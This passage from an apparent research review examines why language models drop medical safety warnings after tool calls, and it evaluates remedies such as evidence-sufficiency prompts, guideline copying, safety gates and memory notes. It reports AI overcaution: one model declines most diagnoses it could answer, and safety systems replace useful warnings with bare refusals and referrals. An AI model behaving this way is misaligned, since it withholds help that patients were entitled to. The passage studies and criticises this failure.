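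If competition for attention causes the loss of warnings, irrelevant text should reduce them, and longer text should reduce them more. Repeating the important fact next to the question should restore some of the warnings. If the woman got the warning just as often after 100,000 tokens of unrelated prose, competition for attention would not explain a loss caused by a much shorter tool specification.

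The evidence is mixed. Hadeliya and colleagues found that padding raised refusal rates in one model and lowered them in another. Gamage suspects that some formatting rules weakened over long sessions because attention was diluted. Takehi and colleagues reduced failures to refuse by repeating the original request just before the answer, as we would expect if diluted attention were the cause.

Other results fit this explanation less well. In CURATe, moving the mention of a user's allergy or other risk closer to the relevant question lowered pass rates. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, padding a chat to about the length of an input with tools reduced the separation of refusal scores by an average of only 0.021, compared with 0.136 for the full set of tool text. Their inputs may have been far shorter than a medical record, though, so length could have a larger effect in longer inputs.

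A sound paired test states in the question that the woman takes warfarin. This puts the fact close to the answer, where competition from other text should be easiest to overcome. If the model still left out the warning, that would suggest a cause other than forgetting the fact. For example, the record might have weakened the developer's standing instruction to mention drug interactions.

### Reporting instead of advising

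The interaction checker may also change what counts as a complete answer. Without it, the model has to work out what the woman should do. Once the model has sent two drug names and received "major interaction: bleeding risk", it may respond as if passing on that result were the whole task. An answer such as "The checker found a major interaction" is accurate, but it leaves out the signs of bleeding and when to seek emergency care.

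No experiment described so far switches the task from reporting to advising while holding the supplied information constant. The closest evidence on cautionary statements comes from the Kawasaki disease study, where they almost disappeared from GPT-4o's answers when the user was introduced as a doctor. This shows how much a model's inference about what the user wants can affect its answers, but the study involved no tools.

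The refusals that opened by describing the image, in the study by Takehi and colleagues, resemble reporting, but they were answers to harmful requests.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested the agent role separately from the tools. A system prompt that encouraged tool use but provided no tools changed refusal rates by between −2.4 and +8.2 percentage points, so telling models to act as agents wasn't enough to consistently lower refusals. Models may still switch from giving advice to writing a report once they have an actual tool result, and refusal rates don't measure whether an answer has become narrower.

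The higher scores for further tests in the breast cancer study suggested that search tools may sometimes have the opposite effect. But those models were writing full treatment plans, which required more than a search result, whereas a drug interaction checker returns something that already looks like an answer.

To test whether a narrower task explains the loss of safety guidance, an evaluator could keep the same checker report in the prompt and change only the final instruction. One version would end with "Answer the question using this report", and the other would add "Advise the user on what to do". Asking for advice may increase warnings anyway, so the evaluator would also need to add that sentence to the version without a report. If the sentence helped no more with the report than without it, a narrower task would be a poor explanation for the loss.

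### Where the predictions differ

The table treats each explanation as if it applied to warnings and were the only cause. "Lost" means that the warning, or part of it, is expected to appear less often than in the plain answer. In every version, the woman mentions her warfarin in her question. The checker's report names the bleeding risk but omits the danger signs.

| What the evaluator adds | Weaker refusal signal | Poor transfer from chat | Deference to text | Competition for attention | Reporting a result |
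|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long irrelevant text | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Irrelevant tool, standard format | Lost | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Same tool, described in plain text | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Accurate label without the caution | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Checker's report in the prompt | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| Same report, with a request for advice | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept |

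The plain-text tool is the least decisive of these tests. If warnings returned, that would show that the standard format matters. But a model could have learned to associate that format with tasks where nobody expects a warning, in which case poor transfer from chat would still be the underlying cause.

Answers that use the checker's report also need to be scored item by item. A model that defers to the report and one that merely summarises it would both mention the bleeding risk and omit black stools. With a single score for "warned about bleeding", both answers would count as complete, and the data would not show the omission that these two explanations predict.

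## What helps a model keep its safety guidance?

Developers can try to protect a warning through the model's instructions, the way it handles source text, a check of the answer before it is sent, or notes carried over from earlier conversations. Researchers have tested each of these, and most report a benefit and a drawback. None of them measured retention, so a method that makes answers safer overall may not restore the bleeding warning that the woman with the sore knee loses when the model uses an interaction checker. SafeKeep, which screens for harmful requests, would not restore it.

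### Instructions to check the evidence

The simplest remedy is a better prompt. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) compared two prompts on four models. The standard prompt asked for an answer that was as accurate and safe as possible. The evidence-sufficiency prompt told the model to list the evidence it had and the evidence it lacked, decide whether it had enough, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it didn't. Each model answered the same 300 questions with both prompts, which gave 1,200 pairs of answers. Afrasyab had removed a clinical detail or test result from many of the questions.

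The main outcome, unsafe overconfidence (giving a definite recommendation on insufficient or contradictory information), fell from 49.3% of answers to 24.7%. Potentially harmful treatment recommendations fell from 13.2% to 3.3%, and correct abstention (holding back when the information was insufficient) rose from 32.8% to 66.9%. The models also asked for missing information in about 64% of answers, up from 10.6%. The study didn't count warnings or refusals of harmful requests, but asking what other medicines someone takes is close to safety guidance.

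These figures all come from one LLM judge, GPT-5.4-nano. When Claude Sonnet 5 scored the same pairs, the fall in unsafe overconfidence was 13.1 points instead of 24.7. Across all 3,534 answers that both judges scored, GPT-5.4-nano rated 1,147 unsafe that Sonnet rated safe, and the reverse happened only 15 times.

False alarms raised equally often for both prompts would make the gain look smaller. If Sonnet is roughly right, GPT-5.4-nano must have raised more false alarms about the standard answers than about the others, perhaps because the standard answers were less explicit about uncertainty. Doctors' ratings support Sonnet. Two doctors reviewed 46 readable answers that only GPT-5.4-nano had called unsafe, and they judged all 46 safe. In another sample, GPT-5.4-nano caught all six answers that most of the doctors considered unsafe, but it also flagged about 27 of the 60 safe ones.

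So the smaller gain is probably more accurate. The paper doesn't report Sonnet's scores for harmful treatment and correct abstention, so those two results are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

The drawback varied by model. Afrasyab measured it on 330 pairs of answers to cases that contained enough information for a diagnosis, where holding back is a mistake.

| Model | Unsafe overconfidence: standard prompt | Unsafe overconfidence: evidence prompt | Change in correct diagnoses |
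|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | −2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | −7 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | −10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | −58 points |

Claude gained the most safety and lost a modest amount of accuracy. Gemini's correct diagnoses fell from 75% to 17% because it declined to diagnose 82% of the cases it could have answered. Overall, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%, but none of the four models had a drop close to that 30-point average. The four models' changes average only 19 points, so either Gemini supplied far more than a quarter of the cases or one of the figures is wrong. A single LLM judge scored the diagnoses, and no clinician has checked its decisions.

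Part of the safety gain came from the prompt's structure. On a smaller set of questions, unsafe overconfidence was 46.7% with the standard prompt, 37.7% with the same headings but no instruction to hold back, and 22.9% with the full prompt. When Afrasyab kept the headings but told the models to commit to a definite answer, unsafe overconfidence rose to 79.8%. A developer who adds a safety checklist but also demands a clear answer every time could therefore get more unsafe answers than with no checklist. The reminder in DoseBench also had a drawback: it reduced approvals of prohibited doses but increased over-refusal.

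The evidence prompt did little when the question was complete. Unsafe overconfidence on the full diagnostic cases fell only from 64.0% to 57.3%, which could be chance. The prompt would probably help the woman most if she forgot to mention her warfarin, because the model might then ask about her other medicines. If she mentions it, the model already has the fact it needs, and the study gives little reason to expect the prompt to improve its answer. None of the prompts involved tools, so it's unclear whether the effect would last after a tool call.

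### Copying the source instead of rewriting it

A model that rewrites a guideline can drop a caution or change its meaning. In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) had models select text from hospital and national guidelines without rewriting it. In the most reliable version for short guidelines, the software numbers every line, the model returns the numbers of the relevant lines, and the software prints those lines. This prevents the model from inventing a dose, although it can still choose the wrong lines.

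The researchers also tried a "Safety" setting, in which they asked the model for the smallest set of full sentences that answered the question. The model had to label each sentence as answering the question, adding a required detail or being critical to safety. Clinicians compared the two settings on 96 emergency care questions answered by the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They rated relevance and completeness, not warnings alone, and the questions didn't involve refusals.

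| Clinicians' rating | Line selection | Safety setting |
|---|---|---|
| Very relevant | 69.8% | 85.4% |
| Just the right amount of information | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

The Safety setting produced shorter and more relevant answers, but 16 of the 96 had a major omission. For a question about treating pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, the short answer kept the main treatment but left out the drug that protects the stomach, the advice about stomach side effects, and the follow-up with cardiology. Every sentence in the answer was an accurate copy, so a check for invented content would have missed these omissions. The model left out some safety-critical sentences even though it had a label for them.

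The prompts also had different instructions about how much text to include, so the comparison doesn't show that line numbers caused the better result. The published line-selection prompt tells the model to select the maximum number of relevant lines and to include a line when in doubt. With the same instruction, the Safety prompt might have led the model to omit much less. The three clinicians were also authors of the paper, and all three rated the same answers for only 12 questions.

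The drawback of asking for more text is longer answers. Line selection averaged 109 words per answer on the short hospital guidelines, compared with 45 for the Safety setting. On long national guidelines, GPT-5 mini's selections averaged 441 words. In a third method, the model first drafted an answer from memory, then looked for guideline sentences that supported, corrected or added to it. With GPT-5 mini on the long guidelines, this method recovered 97% of the medical terms in the reference answers, compared with 94% for line selection, and used fewer than half as many words.

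In *SafeLLM*, the model drafts an answer first, but the final answer contains only sentences from the guideline. The draft is essentially a plain answer, so it would probably contain the warnings the model gives by default, and keeping them could help retention. But if the draft mentioned warfarin and the guideline didn't, the final answer would omit the warning. A method that only copies from a source can't include warnings the source lacks, so a developer would need to keep the draft's warnings as well, marked as coming from the model and not from the guideline.

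### Checks before the answer goes out

*HandsOnAid* (Salvi, Muna and Mushfique, 2026) tests a safety check in a first-aid assistant that runs offline on a phone. The assistant uses Gemma 2B, a small open model, which the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on 5,550 first-aid questions and answers. In the version with a *safety gate*, the same model labels its own answer safe or unsafe. If the label is "unsafe", the user instead gets a fixed message with advice not to move the person or let them eat, drink or take medicine, and to keep checking that they are breathing and responsive.

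Four LLM judges scored the answers to 41 emergency questions on a scale from 0 to 5. The scoring rules include twelve "safety overrides", dangerous faults that cap an answer's score at 1 however good the rest is. Most are harmful actions, such as removing an object embedded in a wound or giving water to an unconscious person. Others are omissions, such as leaving out rescue breaths for someone who has nearly drowned. The test does not score refusals.

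| Configuration | Mean score | Mean score, life-threatening cases | Answers flagged by at least one judge | Answers flagged by all four | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.26 | 1.11 | 16 | 6 | 134 |
| Original model with retrieval | 1.39 | 1.14 | 19 | 6 | 162 |
| Fine-tuned | 2.34 | 1.98 | 9 | 4 | 43 |
| Fine-tuned, higher numerical precision | 2.32 | 1.93 | 11 | 4 | 43 |
| Fine-tuned, second try if too short | 2.36 | 2.11 | 8 | 5 | 45 |
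| Fine-tuned with safety gate | 2.32 | 2.11 | 9 | 2 | 42 |
| Fine-tuned with retrieval | 2.51 | 2.16 | 8 | 4 | 43 |

Only the fine-tuning made a clear difference. The gate cut the number of answers that all four judges flagged from four to two, but it left the mean score almost unchanged. One reason is that the gate's replacement message can score at most 2. It can keep a dangerous instruction from the user, but it doesn't provide the help they may need, such as how to stop severe bleeding.

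The gate also didn't check for some of the worst faults. When asked about a forearm wound still bleeding after ten minutes of firm pressure, the fine-tuned model recommended more pressure and never mentioned a tourniquet. For a conscious adult who was choking, it recommended CPR and left out back blows. All four judges flagged both answers, but neither fault was on the gate's list, which consisted mostly of harmful actions. The gate also needs a second pass through the model, and a complete answer already took about 15 seconds on a Pixel 7 Pro without that pass.

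*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) uses separate models for the checks. A small model first sorts the patient's question by type of risk, can ask about facts such as pregnancy or age, and writes safety instructions. GPT-4o-mini then drafts the answer. One evaluator scores the draft for clinical risk and another for hallucination (false or unsupported claims), both from 1 to 5. The system releases the answer only if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise, GPT-4o-mini revises the draft up to three times. If the draft still fails, the patient gets a refusal and a referral.

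The process uses two evaluators because an answer can be cautious but wrong, or accurate but dangerous. In one test without the hallucination evaluator, the average clinical risk stayed low, but 42% of the answers had a high hallucination score. The whole process takes an average of 13.8 seconds per question.

CareGuardAI's main results are less convincing. On 466 patient questions, 98.7% of its answers met both limits, compared with 84.5% for GPT-4o-mini alone. But the system keeps revising an answer until its own evaluators approve it, so a high approval rate is nearly guaranteed. The hallucination evaluator also makes mistakes, giving a false medical answer a higher risk score than a true one only about 77% of the time. Having an independent judge or a panel of clinicians score the answers would have been a better test.

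The clinical evaluator mostly looks for things an answer shouldn't contain, such as a diagnosis, a prescription or support for a harmful plan. An answer that told the woman to "ask your doctor about pain relief" would probably pass even if it didn't mention bleeding. To catch a lost warning, a checker needs a list of the warnings the answer should include. One way to get this list is to ask the model the same question without tools and extract the warnings from its answer. The checker could then compare them with the final answer. This would require at least one extra answer per question, and the checker would have to recognise warnings that the added information had made unnecessary.

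### Notes from earlier conversations

Sometimes the reason for caution is in an earlier conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes *safety summaries*, short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If someone hints at harming another person in one conversation and asks a question that seems ordinary in the next, ChatGPT can use the note to recognize why the question needs a more careful answer. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to act on this context, for example by calming the situation or withholding dangerous details.

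OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses across several conversations improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm. Within a single long conversation, they improved by 16% and 50%, respectively. The single-conversation gains presumably come from the training, since the summaries are meant to link separate conversations.

The company ran these tests internally and gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 10% to 15% or from 60% to 90%. The tests measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response, which can include refusing, so they provide little evidence about medical warnings. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, which suggests that some contained errors. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and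 without the summaries.

The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they would not help the woman who mentioned her warfarin last month. OpenAI also keeps them for a limited time. That makes sense for a crisis and for privacy, but some people take warfarin for life, and a record of it may need to last as long.

A similar note about serious drug risks, such as "takes warfarin", could still be useful. In PReMind, GPT-6.1-Sol did far better when the researchers supplied the stored facts than when it had to decide to search for them. With the note already in the context, the model would not have to decide to search. The note would need regular updating, because an old one about a drug the user no longer takes could lead to the wrong advice.

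### When more warnings make things worse

All these remedies can make a model more cautious, which isn't always safer. Extra warnings can replace the help someone needs, hide the one warning that matters, or lead people to stop reading warnings.

The evidence for replacement is the strongest, and some of it comes from CareGuardAI's examples. In one, a woman who is six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin. GPT-4o-mini tells her to consult her healthcare provider, then explains that doctors may recommend low doses for women at risk of pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy), but that regular or high doses are usually inadvisable because of risks to the baby. Nasarian and colleagues consider this answer high-risk because it prescribes a drug without enough knowledge of the patient.

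CareGuardAI's replacement says that aspirin has specific uses and can pose risks to her and the baby, and refers her to her obstetrician or midwife. It no longer distinguishes low doses from regular ones, so by the measure of retention, the safety system has removed the original answer's most useful warning. That warning would give her a reason not to take ordinary aspirin for a headache tonight.

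In another example, about a grandmother's leftover oxycodone, the original answer is to start with one pill. Blocking that answer is clearly right, but the replacement contains only a refusal to recommend someone else's prescription medicine and a referral to a professional. It leaves out that opioids can dangerously slow breathing, which might change the user's mind.

Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that the system can be too conservative, and that unnecessary referrals cost money and burden clinics. Models without an added safety system can have the same problem, as when they withheld tapering schedules in IatroBench. A single instruction can cause it, as Gemini's lost diagnoses show.

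There is less evidence that extra text makes readers miss warnings. Clinicians found unnecessary material in 29% of the line-selection answers in *SafeLLM*, but nobody tested whether readers then missed the important part. None of the remedy studies tested whether repeated warnings teach people to ignore them. That would take an experiment with real users over time, because a judge reading one answer doesn't see repeated warnings.

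The best reply to the objection is that safety guidance should be specific to the case. "Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin unless your doctor agrees, and get emergency help if your stools turn black" applies to this woman and she can act on it, while "Consult a healthcare professional" would fit almost any medical question. A developer can cut much of the general caution and still keep the specific warning.

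Some results suggest that models can be cautious in this way. In a sample of answers that the evidence prompt had changed from unsafe to safe, Afrasyab found that most either asked for particular tests, history or examination findings, or explicitly declined to diagnose from the available information. Vague hedging was rare. In *HandsOnAid*, the fine-tuned model wrote about a third as many words as the original and had fewer dangerous faults, so safer answers don't have to be longer.

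A model needs specific facts to give specific guidance. If the woman hasn't said what else she takes, the model can't know that bleeding is the main danger, and a general referral may be part of a good answer. It can still ask whether she takes a blood thinner and explain that whether ibuprofen is safe for her depends on the answer.
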